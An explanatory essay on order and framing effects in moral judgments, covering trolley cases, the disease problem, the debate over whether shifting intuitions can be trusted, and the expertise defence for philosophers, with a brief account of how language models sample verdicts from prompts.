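# Order and Framing Effects in the Moral Judgments of Philosophers and Language Models

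## The trolley cases and the two kinds of shift

Order and framing effects are changes in moral judgment caused by how a case is presented, while its facts stay the same. People may judge a dilemma more harshly if they have just considered another one, and two groups given the same facts in different words may favour opposite policies. Psychologists have measured these effects since the early 1980s, mostly in students and other people without philosophical training, but professional philosophers and AI language models show them too. The effects matter to philosophy because moral philosophers treat judgments about imagined cases as evidence for and against general principles.

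### Switch, Push and Drop

Much of the research uses the trolley cases. Philippa Foot brought the runaway trolley into moral philosophy in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson added its best-known variant in 1976. In Switch, a runaway vehicle is heading for five people, and someone can throw a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, which many authors call Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person off a bridge into the vehicle's path, which stops the vehicle and kills the person. One person dies and five live in both cases, but people tend to approve of throwing the switch and disapprove of the push.

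Push differs from Switch, though, in that the agent both uses the victim and touches him, and either feature might explain the disapproval. To separate the two, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave some participants a version called Drop, in which a lever drops the person through a trapdoor into the vehicle's path. The victim's body still stops the vehicle, but the agent does not touch him.

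Many philosophers explain the difference between Switch and Push by the Doctrine of the Double Effect, the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided he does not intend the killing. Later Catholic writers turned it into a list of conditions, two versions of which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. Roughly, the act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one, the bad effect must not produce the good one, and the good must be great enough to make up for the harm. In a stock example, one bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while another bombs a military target, foreseeing just as many civilian deaths. Under the Doctrine, the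 first raid is wrong and the second may be permissible.

The Doctrine sorts the trolley cases by whether the victim's death is a means or a side effect, which can be tested by asking whether the rescue would still work without the victim. In Switch, throwing the switch would save the five even if nobody were on the side track, so the death is a side effect. In Push and Drop, the vehicle would run on and kill the five if nobody were on the bridge or the trapdoor, so the victim is the means. The Doctrine therefore separates Switch from Push but treats Push and Drop alike, since physical contact is irrelevant to it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants to score each case from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Giving Push and Switch the same score is an equivalence rating, which conflicts with the Doctrine. Later in the questionnaire, they asked about the principle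 itself, namely whether using one person's death as a means of saving others is better than, worse than or the same as killing one person as a side effect of saving others.

Philosophers dispute how well the Doctrine accounts for the cases. The person who pushes needs a heavy body in the way and would be delighted if the victim survived, so one can argue that the death is a side effect even in Push. Warren Quinn responded to this kind of difficulty by shifting the emphasis from intended harm to intended involvement. On his version, it counts against an act that the agent deliberately involves the victim to further a purpose through that involvement. In 2008, Thomson herself came to think that a bystander is not permitted to throw the switch. If she is right, there is no contrast for the Doctrine to explain.

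### Order of cases, order of options, choice of words

Three kinds of shift turn up in the experiments, and two of them share the name "order effect".

A case order effect is a change in a person's verdict on one case caused by which other case they judged before it. Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008) gave people both Switch and Push, in one order or the other. They found that 94 percent judged throwing the switch acceptable when Switch came first, compared with 78 percent when it came after Push. *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2011) reviews these results.

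An option order effect is a change in an answer caused by which option is listed first. Suppose one version of a questionnaire describes Switch and lists "throw the switch" above "do nothing", and another version reverses the two options. If more people choose to throw the switch when that option is listed first, they show an option order effect, even though each person has judged only one case.

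A framing effect is a change in a verdict caused by describing the same facts or choice in different words, as when people prefer a plan described as "saving five" to the same plan described as "killing one".

Case order effects and option order effects are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and they call for different precautions. Someone who has judged Push before Switch may have settled on a rule, or may want to be consistent with their first answer. They could in principle learn something about Switch from thinking about Push, but they learn nothing about whether one may throw a switch from an answer's position in a list. Shuffling the answers evens out an option order effect across a large sample. It does not remove a case order effect, which disappears only if each person judges a single case.

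Many philosophers use "framing effect" more loosely than this, to cover both wording and the order of scenarios, as Demaree-Cotton (2014) does in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* Wiegmann and colleagues also mention the order of facts within one case, such as giving an act's bad consequences before its good ones. That is closer to framing, because the reader gets the same case in a different form.

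### The disease problem

The classic framing effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 chose between A and B, and another group of 155 read the same story and chose between C and D.

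| Programme | Description | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| B | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that none will be | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| D | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will | 78% |

A and C are the same programme, because if 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die. B and D are the same gamble, since "all saved" means "nobody dies" and "none saved" means "600 die". On average, the gamble saves 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200 people and 400 die, which are the numbers the safe programme gives for certain.

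So arithmetic favours neither programme, and a reasonable person could prefer certainty or the gamble. But it is inconsistent to prefer certainty under one description and the gamble under the other, and the majorities in the two groups differed in this way. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The contradiction is between the groups, and the gap of 50 percentage points is far too wide to be due to chance.

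Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional unit counts for less than the one before. If, for illustration, the value is the square root of the number of lives, and we ignore the theory's adjustments to the probabilities, then saving 200 for certain is worth about 14.1. A one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or about 8.2, so the certain option is better. When the outcomes are counted as deaths, the values are negative. Losing 400 for certain is worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth about −16.3, so the gamble is better. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 dead, which makes every survivor a gain, while "die" sets it at nobody dead, which makes every death a loss.

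Some critics reply that supposedly equivalent descriptions can convey different information. But the pattern recurs well beyond the original story. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants that described the same moral options in positive or negative terms. In experiments where each group saw only one wording, the groups differed by half a standard deviation on average. This fell to 0.22 standard deviations after the researchers corrected for small studies with weak results that had probably gone unpublished.

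### Early findings with the trolley

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, studied the effects of both wording and order. Their first study varied the wording of several life-and-death dilemmas, including Switch. Half the participants read that throwing the switch would result in the death of the one and doing nothing in the death of the five. The other half read that throwing the switch would result in the five being saved and doing nothing in the one being saved. Participants rated their agreement with each option from −5 to +5. Average agreement with throwing the switch was +0.65 under the "save" wording and −0.78 under the "kill" wording, so the change in wording moved the average from agreement to disagreement.

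The second study varied order and found less consistent effects. Petrinovich and O'Neill gave participants one of three series of dilemmas, forwards or backwards. Order changed the pattern of answers in the series made up entirely of trolley cases, but they found no major effect in the other two, which mixed different kinds of story. They concluded that such effects "were not always large nor did they always appear".

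Wiegmann and colleagues later reanalysed these data to test whether the rating of any single case depended on its position. One of the mixed series combined Switch with a case in which scanning a healthy person's brain kills him but saves five, and another in which a surgeon takes a healthy person's organs to save five. Agreement with throwing the switch averaged 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it came last. The original test, of the series as a whole, had shown no significant effect. The new comparison, with about sixty people, only just reached significance and would be weak evidence by itself. The evidence from the all-trolley series was stronger. Ratings of Switch dropped clearly when it came last, as did ratings of a case in which a button makes the trolley jump onto a bridge and run over one person, while ratings of Push stayed the same.

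The data from Lanteri and colleagues have the same asymmetry. Putting Push first lowered approval of Switch by 16 points, but approval of Push was 46 percent in one order and 48 percent in the other. Wiegmann and colleagues found signs of this asymmetry in several other studies. They proposed that an act most people approve of loses support when it directly follows an act most people condemn, while approval of the condemned act hardly changes. Their own experiment, with three intermediate cases between Switch and Push, largely supported this. In the Lanteri data, the gap between Switch and Push shrinks from nearly fifty points to about thirty when Push comes first, so the contrast that the Doctrine of the Double Effect is meant to explain depends partly on the order of the cases.

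### Verdicts as evidence

That matters beyond survey design because philosophers build on such contrasts. Thomson's 1976 paper is a good example. Foot had suggested that the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to save. This explains why a surgeon may not cut up one healthy person to save five patients, since he would be killing one rather than letting five die. It also explains why the driver of a runaway trolley may steer away from five people and towards one, since he kills somebody either way. Thomson then replaced the driver with a passenger, who kills nobody and merely lets five die if he does nothing. Under Foot's principle, he may not turn the trolley. Thomson judged that he may, just as the driver may, and concluded that the principle needed replacing.

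*Framing Effects*, a set of lecture slides on moral psychology, presents this reasoning as a short argument. Its premises are the verdicts that the surgeon's case differs morally from the driver's and that the driver's does not differ from the passenger's, with no further support for either. Thomson commented, "One's intuitions are, I think, fairly sharp on these matters." If such a verdict would have been different after a different preceding case, the argument loses a premise.

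Philosophers do not have to accept every verdict, however. In reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in 1971, they adjust case verdicts and principles to each other until they fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Rawls began with considered judgments, meaning those a person makes when well informed, calm and without a stake in the result, and he allowed people to discard judgments in which they had little confidence. They then look for principles that accommodate and explain the remaining judgments. Where a principle and a verdict clash, they may revise either. In the wide form that Rawls favoured, they also weigh rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant theories from outside ethics.

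Suppose someone is confident that it is permissible to throw the switch but not to push. The Doctrine of the Double Effect fits both verdicts. They then consider Loop, whose text Andow (2019) gives in full in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?* The side track now curves back towards the five, so the trolley would reach them from the other side if the one person's body did not stop it. Throwing the switch feels much as it did before, but the rescue now depends on the trolley hitting the one person, so the Doctrine counts against it. The person can give up the verdict on Loop, give up the Doctrine, or look for a better principle. Their choice may depend on what they have just read. Andow reports an experiment by Liao and colleagues in which more people accepted throwing the switch in Loop directly after reading Switch than directly after reading a case where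 a button moves a bystander into the trolley's path. If such effects persist through all later revisions, the result is path dependence, in which a person's final conclusion depends on the order in which they met the considerations.

### How a language model answers

A language model generates each verdict from a text called the prompt, rather than looking it up. The prompt may contain instructions, the case, the question and a list of permitted answers. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program then picks one token according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. The two steps repeat on the longer text until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely one.

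If a model gives "permissible" a probability of 0.7 after reading Switch, roughly seven of ten identical requests will return "permissible" and three will return the other answer. A single changed answer after a change in wording is therefore weak evidence of a framing effect, and researchers need many samples or the probabilities themselves. The model computes those probabilities from the whole prompt, including the order of the options and the letters that label them, but an earlier case affects them only if it is in the same conversation. Experimenters can rule out case order effects in a model by starting a new conversation for each case. It is harder to remove the influence of an earlier case on a person who has already thought about Push.

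A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, often several paragraphs, before it answers. The model computes its final answer from text that includes these steps, so a principle that appears early in the reasoning can determine the verdict. The model also samples these steps, so two runs on the same prompt may use different principles.

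## The view that shifting verdicts cannot be trusted

Some philosophers conclude from such shifts that people should not rely on moral verdicts they cannot back up. The best-known argument comes from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who wrote in 2008 that "no moral intuitions are justified noninferentially" (quoted in *Framing Effects*). A moral intuition, as he defines it, is a strong moral belief that a person holds immediately, meaning without inferring it from other beliefs. It need not be a snap reaction: Thomson thought hard about the surgeon and the trolley driver before she judged that their cases differ, but her verdict counts as an intuition because she did not infer it from other beliefs.

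Sinnott-Armstrong argues against moral intuitionism, the theory that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without support from other beliefs. Hermann (2017) explains the theory's appeal in *Sinnott-Armstrong's Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism*. People seem unable to give further reasons for some beliefs, such as that it is wrong to kill an innocent person for fun. Also, if every belief needed support from another, the chain of reasons would never end, and intuitionists think it can stop at beliefs like this one.

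### The argument from framing

Demaree-Cotton quotes the 2008 argument, which has four premises and a conclusion. In slightly simpler words:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, they need support from other beliefs to be justified in holding them.
2. Where moral intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
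4. People ought to know this.
5. So in those circumstances, people are not justified in their moral intuitions unless other beliefs support them.

Sinnott-Armstrong uses "framing effects" loosely to include case order effects. The fourth premise limits the argument to people who could be expected to know the research. In a later version he gave children and medieval peasants as examples of people who could not.

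People disagree about which intuitions are correct, so the argument for the second premise relies on inconsistency to show that intuitions are unreliable. Suppose someone reads the "kill" wording of Switch and judges that it is wrong to turn the trolley. Demaree-Cotton points out that this commits them to the same verdict on the same story told in a Scottish accent, because an accent cannot make an act right or wrong. For the same reason, it commits them to the same verdict under the "save" wording, which describes the same act and the same deaths. If they would have judged differently under that wording, one of the two verdicts is false. The process has then produced a mistake, McDonald and colleagues write, "even if we do not know which one". The same argument applies to order, because which story someone reads first does not change what happens to the people on the tracks.

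Lanteri and colleagues found that approval of throwing the switch was 94 percent when Switch came first and 78 percent when it followed Push. If throwing the switch is acceptable, reading Push first raised the share of mistaken verdicts from 6 to 22 percent. If it is not, reading Switch first raised that share from 78 to 94 percent. Either way, one order produced 16 more mistaken verdicts per hundred than the other, so the argument does not depend on which verdict is right.

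Sinnott-Armstrong set no exact limit that would settle whether 16 in a hundred is too many, but his examples of unreliability were a process that is wrong at least half the time and a belief with a 45 percent chance of being false. Demaree-Cotton objects that the second premise is therefore too strong, because framing might change only a few verdicts. In her amended version, intuitions are unreliable only if they are sufficiently likely to depend on the frame. The third premise must then be that they are, and she complains that Sinnott-Armstrong assumed this probability was large without estimating it.

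The philosopher Joshua May has also argued that framing changes only a minority of moral judgments, and by small amounts. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) replied in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* that framing would be a problem even if May's estimates were right. They later explained that the tolerable amount of error depends on the stakes, since mistaken moral judgments can "break apart families, friends, and societies". That is plausible, but it means no single error rate separates trustworthy verdicts from the rest. The strength of the argument against trusting shifting verdicts then depends on how often verdicts change and what people use them for.

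### Not knowing whether one's own verdict is affected

If order changes the verdict on Switch for a minority of people, someone who thinks it permissible to throw the switch may hope to be in the majority. They cannot easily find out by introspection, because a verdict that depends on order may feel no different. Regina Rini made a similar argument in 2013, which *Framing Effects* also discusses. She wrote that "we are not in a position to introspectively isolate and abstract away" from such influences, and that people may wrongly believe they have done so.

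Sinnott-Armstrong argues that people who know about the experiments can reasonably assign a high probability to any given moral intuition being mistaken. He thinks they should apply that probability to their own verdict on Switch, unless they have specific evidence that it belongs to a more reliable class of intuitions.

He supported this step in 2011 with an example about wine, which Hermann describes. In the example, 60 percent of the wine sold in California was made there. Someone who buys a glass in California, and has not tasted it or learned anything else about it, should put the probability that it is Californian at 0.6. They should lower that figure sharply if they learn that the glass came from a shop where 99 percent of the wine is Italian, and raise it if they learn that it came from a Californian winery that sells only its own wine. Until they learn something of this kind, 0.6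 remains reasonable, even if the glass did come from the Italian shop. If they then taste the wine and it strikes them as Californian, but they have no idea why, this impression should not change the figure unless they are an expert taster. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks an immediate moral judgment is like that impression, and that the experiments supply the general rate, as the 60 percent does for the wine.

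*Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* (Ballantyne and Thurow, 2013) describes the dilemma this creates for the intuitionist. If a person has no reason to think that a moral belief is reliable, the belief is unjustified. If they do have a reason, they have another belief that supports it, so it is not justified without inference. Ballantyne and Thurow reject the argument because they think it relies on a dubious assumption about how evidence defeats justification.

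A more basic weakness is that the argument generalizes from some intuitions to all of them. Its five steps reach a conclusion only about circumstances in which framing effects occur. Sinnott-Armstrong can extend that conclusion to every moral belief only if the experiments cover a fair sample of moral beliefs. Dilemmas about trolleys and epidemics are hardly a fair sample, since psychologists choose them partly because people find them difficult. Hermann objects that the studies show at most what can interfere with true moral belief, not that moral beliefs in general have a high error rate. She also thinks it odd to imagine people assigning probabilities to their conviction that murder for fun is wrong, which she does not regard as open to reasonable doubt. Hebert (2013), in *Sinnott-Armstrong on intuitionism*, likewise denies that the three studies behind the 2008 argument are evidence about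 all moral intuitions in all circumstances.

Sinnott-Armstrong has grounds besides framing effects for the general claim. Musschenga (2010), in *The epistemic value of intuitive moral judgements*, lists five conditions, taken from a 2006 paper, under which Sinnott-Armstrong thinks a belief needs confirmation. The believer may be partial, other people may disagree with no independent reason to prefer either side, emotion may cloud the judgment, the circumstances may encourage illusions, or the belief may come from an unreliable source. Framing effects count as illusions. His later conclusion from framing evidence alone is narrower. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of "some of our moral judgments". The experiments support this claim much better than the general one.

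### Verdicts about knowledge

Experimental philosophers, who use surveys and experiments to study philosophical questions, have raised similar doubts outside ethics. They question what Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, calls the method of cases, in which philosophers use verdicts on imagined cases to support or refute general theories. In 2008, Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg tested one such verdict, on the Truetemp case.

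Keith Lehrer introduced this case in 1990 as a counterexample to reliabilism, the theory that a person knows something if they have a true belief that comes from a reliable process. In the version Swain and her colleagues used, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that his estimates of the temperature around him are always right. Charles is unaware of the change. A few weeks later he believes that it is 71 degrees in his room, and it is. Reliabilism implies that he knows the temperature, but Lehrer thought he does not.

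The participants were 228 undergraduates. Each read four short stories in one of eight orders and rated how far they agreed that the character had knowledge, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In a clear case of knowledge, a chemistry professor has read in a leading journal that mixing two floor cleaners produces a poisonous gas. In a clear case of ignorance, a man has a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, but these feelings are right only about half the time. The researchers excluded eight participants for misjudging one of the clear cases.

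| What people read just before Truetemp | Average agreement that Charles knows |
|---|---|
| The chemistry professor, who knows | 2.4 |
| Nothing (Truetemp came first) | 2.8 |
| The coin-flipper, who does not know | 3.2 |

After reading about the professor, people leaned towards denying that Charles knows, and after reading about the coin-flipper they leaned slightly towards agreeing that he does. Swain and her colleagues concluded that philosophers should not use such an unstable verdict against reliabilism, and they questioned the use of intuitions about thought experiments more generally. They also noticed that Lehrer's book discusses clear cases of knowledge just before it presents Truetemp, so his counterexample might persuade readers partly because of where it appears.

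The effect has not replicated well. Ziółkowski (2019), in *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions*, ran three replications, one in Polish and two in English, and found no effect of the preceding case, though he did not regard this as decisive. Most later attempts with larger samples have also found little or no effect. Judgments about Lehrer's case therefore probably don't depend on order, and the study is weak support for a general challenge. However, Horvath reports that most experiments in the field replicate fairly well, and several studies have found order effects on trolley cases, so the sceptic's argument is stronger in ethics than in the theory of knowledge.

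### Worthless, or in need of checking

According to Horvath, this kind of instability might require philosophers to restrict the method of cases or even abandon it. Abandoning it corresponds to the strong conclusion that case verdicts are worthless as evidence, so a theory gains no support from fitting them. Restricting it corresponds to the weak conclusion that philosophers must check verdicts before using them as evidence.

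Sinnott-Armstrong's argument supports only the weak conclusion, since it implies that an intuition needs support from other beliefs, not that it can't be used. Unreliable evidence can also have some value. A yes-or-no method that errs 45 percent of the time still does slightly better than a coin, although nobody should believe something on that basis alone. Asking more people can make up for random error, but not for case order effects, because people who read Push first tend to shift their judgments in the same direction.

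The strong conclusion would need further support, such as Daniel Kahneman's suggestion that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". If he is right, there may be no stable underlying verdict for any check to recover. *Framing Effects* finds too little evidence to decide whether he is right.

A philosopher who accepts the weak conclusion can put a case to people in different orders and wordings and keep the verdicts that stay the same. They can also look for independent support. Hermann explains that Sinnott-Armstrong requires people only to be disposed to accept propositions that support the belief, not to work through an inference. Musschenga thinks even this is too demanding, and that people have some justification for their intuitions if they know what can distort them and are willing to reconsider. But in a 1994 review of attempts to reduce bias, which Musschenga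 cites, Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke found that awareness sometimes removed a bias, sometimes made people correct too little or too much, and sometimes changed nothing, so testing a verdict in another order is a better safeguard than resolving to be careful.

### How an accident becomes a principle

Checking verdicts matters most when people base principles on them. Demaree-Cotton describes a 1996 experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron in which Nick is selling a car from a year in which a third of the cars have a serious defect. The buyer, Kathy, asks which year was affected, and he lies. Participants judged the lie three times, with Kathy as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Of those who began with the stranger, 88 percent rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger, compared with 66 percent of those who began with the friend.

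Someone who begins with the story about the stranger might rate the lie to the friend as worse, and explain this by adopting the principle that people owe more honesty to friends than to strangers. If they had begun with the friend, they might have given both lies the same score and concluded that a lie is equally wrong whoever hears it. The two principles lead to different answers to new questions, such as whether a doctor may be less frank with a patient she has never met. The order of the stories can therefore affect that answer indirectly, by influencing which principle the person adopts.

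The principle will then seem to confirm the verdict, but it provides no independent check, because the person adopted it on the strength of that verdict. They can now infer from a general rule that the lie to the friend is worse, which only looks like the support Sinnott-Armstrong wants. Reflective equilibrium is open to this problem because it counts the fit between principles and verdicts in favour of both. Later cases may count against the principle, but the person will judge them with the principle already in mind, and can give up a conflicting verdict instead. Experiments can test whether order affects the principles of trained philosophers, and models of path dependence can help show whether further reflection would correct the result.

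### Does the argument undermine itself?

Critics reply that the argument proves too much. If people judge trolley cases with the same abilities they use for everyday matters, doubts about their trolley verdicts may spread to their everyday judgments and lead to what Timothy Williamson calls "judgment skepticism". Horvath adds that the sceptic's own principles may depend on case verdicts. For example, Sinnott-Armstrong uses the wine case to support a general rule about probabilities, and readers accept the rule partly because his verdict on the glass seems right. If verdicts on imagined cases need support, his verdict on the glass needs it too.

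Michael Huemer makes a broader objection in *Ethical Intuitionism*. He argues that all judgment and reasoning presuppose phenomenal conservatism, the principle that it is reasonable to believe things are as they seem unless there is reason for doubt. Rejecting it, he concludes, means accepting scepticism about everything. But evidence that a verdict depends on order is a reason for doubt, so one can accept Huemer's principle and still distrust verdicts that shift. According to Hermann, Huemer accepts Sinnott-Armstrong's reading of the evidence and defends a revised intuitionism that can accommodate it.

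Experimental philosophers have tried to limit their challenge. Weinberg restricted it to "esoteric, unusual, far-fetched, or generally outlandish" cases, which would exempt everyday judgments. Horvath notes that it is difficult to draw this line in a non-arbitrary way. Nick's lie about the car is ordinary dishonesty, yet order affected how people judged it. Horvath suggests identifying the suspect verdicts by their use instead, since philosophers typically use verdicts on imagined cases to show what is possible or necessary, which people rarely do in everyday life. He considers the debate unresolved.

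A sceptic who holds only the weak conclusion can answer more simply that the wine verdict needs checking like any other, and that it passes because about 60 of every hundred such glasses will turn out to be Californian however the question is worded. It is harder to say what could support moral verdicts. If every moral intuition needs support from other beliefs, and some of those beliefs must themselves be moral, they need support too, and the regress that intuitionists wanted to stop begins again. The narrower claim that some moral verdicts are unreliable avoids this problem, because verdicts that stay the same across orders and wordings can help to test those that change.

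## The view that training and argument protect moral judgment

Most of the sceptic's evidence came from people who had never studied philosophy. According to Horvath, until about 2010 experimental philosophers worked almost entirely with untrained participants, mostly American undergraduates. Defenders of philosophy replied that these findings do not carry over to trained philosophers, which became known as the expertise defence. Others denied that philosophers rely on intuitions at all.

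### The analogy with mathematics

Ludwig (2007), in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, imagines a survey that asks passers-by in a New York park which of two series of numbers has more members, 0, 1, 2, 3, … or 1, 3, 5, 7, …, or whether they have equally many. They have equally many, because two collections are the same size if their members pair off with none left over, and here 0 pairs with 1, 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and, in general, n with 2n + 1. Ludwig guesses that most people would choose the first series, since it contains all the odd numbers and the even ones too. He expects students at MIT to answer correctly and art students to answer incorrectly, and he thinks nobody would take such a result as a problem for mathematics.

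Ludwig credits the difference to practice in thinking clearly about rule-governed problems and to familiarity with number systems. Both make people better at applying the concept of number they already have, without giving them a new one. He thinks concepts such as knowledge and intention work the same way. Surveyors could teach their participants how thought experiments work and keep only those who respond well, but he thinks this process would end in an education in philosophy, which already trains people to judge cases.

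The analogy shows that mistakes by untrained people need not discredit a method, but it does not show that philosophical training works the way mathematical training does. Passers-by who get the series wrong can follow the pairing and see their mistake, whereas there is no comparable proof of the verdict on Switch.

### Who has to provide the evidence

Weinberg answered the expertise defence by saying that the claim that philosophers have real expertise is an empirical hypothesis that needs testing. Williamson (2009), in *Replies to Ichikawa, Martin and Weinberg*, replied that the same is true of expertise in physics. He argued that if every discipline had to suspend its methods until it passed such a test, all inquiry would stop, including the inquiry needed to interpret the test. He also complained that experimenters looked for framing effects in the kind of judgment philosophers make but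 not in the kind scientists make. He compared them to men who test only women for framing effects, find many, and conclude that women's judgments should not be trusted.

In 2011 Williamson wrote that it would be "foolish to change a well-established methodology" without strong evidence that the change would be an improvement. He added that his critics accept that training improves philosophers' informal arguments, but that they have given no reason to think it improves their judgments about cases any less.

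Weinberg argued in 2007 that people can detect and correct the errors of trustworthy sources such as perception and memory, but not those of philosophical intuition. Grundmann (2010), in *Some hope for intuitions*, replied that a source can provide evidence without meeting this standard, and that intuitions come close to meeting it if they are reliable. In his view, the challenge then comes down to whether intuitions are too unstable to be reliable. The expertise defence bears on that question because experimenters had found the instability in untrained people.

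According to Nado's *Philosophical expertise*, much of the debate has been about which side must produce the evidence. That seems hard to settle. Sinnott-Armstrong's *Burden of Proof in Philosophy* examines rules that assign the burden by the form of a claim, by degree of belief and by consequences, and concludes that none of them helps. Even if the burden falls on the critics, Williamson's argument shows only that philosophers may carry on, and is not evidence that training protects their verdicts.

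### Debate as a safeguard

Williamson has a more specific answer to order effects. He argues that the experiments record single judgments by individuals, while philosophers reach a consensus over years of debate in conferences and journals. In these debates, opponents force each other to consider cases in orders and wordings that favor the opposing view. A philosopher who considered Switch before Push will eventually face someone who starts with Push.

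Williamson adds that if individual verdicts are better than chance, the majority view is more likely to be right. For example, if each of 101 philosophers has a 60 percent chance of being right, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But independence is a strong assumption if most teachers present Switch before Push. Debate introduces other orders only after people have formed an opinion.

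### What practice can teach

Jonathan Weinberg, Chad Gonnerman, Cameron Buckner and Joshua Alexander made the best-known case against the expertise defence in *Are Philosophers Expert Intuiters?* (2010). Bach's *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status …* sets out their argument in order to criticize it. The argument relies on psychological research into other professions, which shows that experience improves judgment in some fields but not in others. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess players consistently do better than novices, while clinical psychiatrists, financial advisers and long-term political forecasters generally do not.

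Weinberg and his colleagues attributed the difference to feedback. In the successful fields, trainees meet "a truly vast array of cases, with clear verdicts swiftly realized". A chess player who overlooks a threat may lose a piece on the next move. In an example from Steve Clarke, a nurse who senses that a patient is about to have a heart attack soon learns whether she was right and can adjust her future hunches. An ethicist who judges that one may throw the switch never gets such feedback. Weinberg and his colleagues concluded that there was no empirical support for the claim that philosophical training improves intuitions. In 2013, Clarke went further and concluded that philosophers are very unlikely to have developed accurate intuitions.

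Williamson thinks philosophers get plenty of feedback. By the end of a doctorate, teachers have usually commented on a student's handling of scores of thought experiments and arguments, and colleagues, audiences and referees continue to do so. This can teach a student to notice details. But a teacher who tells a student that their verdict on Switch is mistaken is comparing it with another verdict. If the teacher's verdict depends on the order of the cases, the student may learn the same error. Horvath points out that philosophers also get no feedback on whether an irrelevant factor has influenced them.

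Bach mainly objects that the research on feedback covers a narrow range of tasks, chiefly prediction, along with interventions and sorting things into pre-set categories. A philosopher who asks what knowledge is does not predict anything, so the findings may not apply. The objection is stronger for theories than for verdicts, because someone who calls an act permissible or wrong is sorting it into a pre-set category. It also weakens the inference that philosophers lack expertise without showing that they have it.

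Bach also distinguishes accuracy from stability. Chess masters often abandon a correct solution after seeing an unrelated problem, yet they understand chess far better than novices. Philosophers might likewise have better theories than other people even if order affects their verdicts. They could then still have expertise in general, but a particular verdict that shifted with order would be weak evidence.

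### Physics, medicine and law

Jesper Ryberg argued in 2013 that ethics is unlike the fields to which defenders of expertise compare it. A beginner will have only a vague intuition, if any, about a hard proof or a complicated chess position, but will have a strong one about Push. Philosophers' moral intuitions therefore do not seem to come from their special experience. Mathematicians and chess players can also check their intuitions against whether the proof is valid or who wins the game, whereas philosophers often use the intuition itself to decide whether a moral theory is acceptable.

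Rini (2014), in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, replies that Ryberg's tests would also rule out obvious experts. People without training readily diagnose their own illnesses, predict how objects will move and decide whether a defendant is guilty, but physicians, physicists and judges are still better at these tasks. Judges also lack an independent check, since their rulings can only be assessed against other legal principles and precedents. In Rini's view, moral philosophers do something similar when they assess a verdict by reflective equilibrium. She grants, for the sake of argument, that mathematics and chess are poor comparisons, and recommends physics, medicine and law instead.

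The comparison with medicine supports the defence less than Rini suggests, because patients recover or fail to recover whatever their doctor believes. She replies that such observations may themselves depend on theory, but they still surprise doctors, whereas ethicists have no comparable observations to surprise them about Switch. Law is a closer match, since lawyers also apply general principles to particular cases and argue about hypothetical ones. But a final court's ruling settles what the law is for practical purposes, and no philosopher has that authority over what is right. Checking verdicts for coherence with principles is also a weak test when the principles came from those verdicts.

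Rini notes that defenders can easily swap one analogy for another, since they only need to show that it is implausible to deny expertise in philosophy while granting it in other fields. She therefore advises critics to test philosophers directly. Defenders could also drop the analogies and identify a particular ability that training improves.

### Reactions, reading and reasoning

Philosophers might be better than other people at three things: having sound first reactions to a case, reading the case correctly, and building and testing arguments about it. A philosopher might have any one of these skills without the others.

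Skill in reading matters because many surveys are harder to interpret than they look. Ludwig discusses one based on a story by Saul Kripke, in which Kurt Gödel stole his theorem from a man called Schmidt. John knows of Gödel only as the theorem's discoverer, and the survey asked whom he is "talking about" when he uses the name "Gödel". This could mean either the person John has in mind or the person the name refers to in English. A philosopher of language would notice the ambiguity and probably see which meaning the surveyors intended. A careful reader of the disease problem can also work out that the two wordings describe the same programmes. But someone who judges Switch after Push may be influenced by the order even if they understand both stories perfectly, so skill in reading offers little protection against case order effects.

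Philosophers practise argument more than any other skill. Skill in argument could help someone notice that their verdicts conflict, but it could equally help them find a principle to defend a verdict they reached by accident. *Forming Impressions*, a book on expertise in perception and intuition, distinguishes the defence that philosophers have better intuitions from the defence that they use intuitions better. On the second view, irrelevant factors may influence philosophers' intuitions, but philosophers still know how to reason well from those intuitions.

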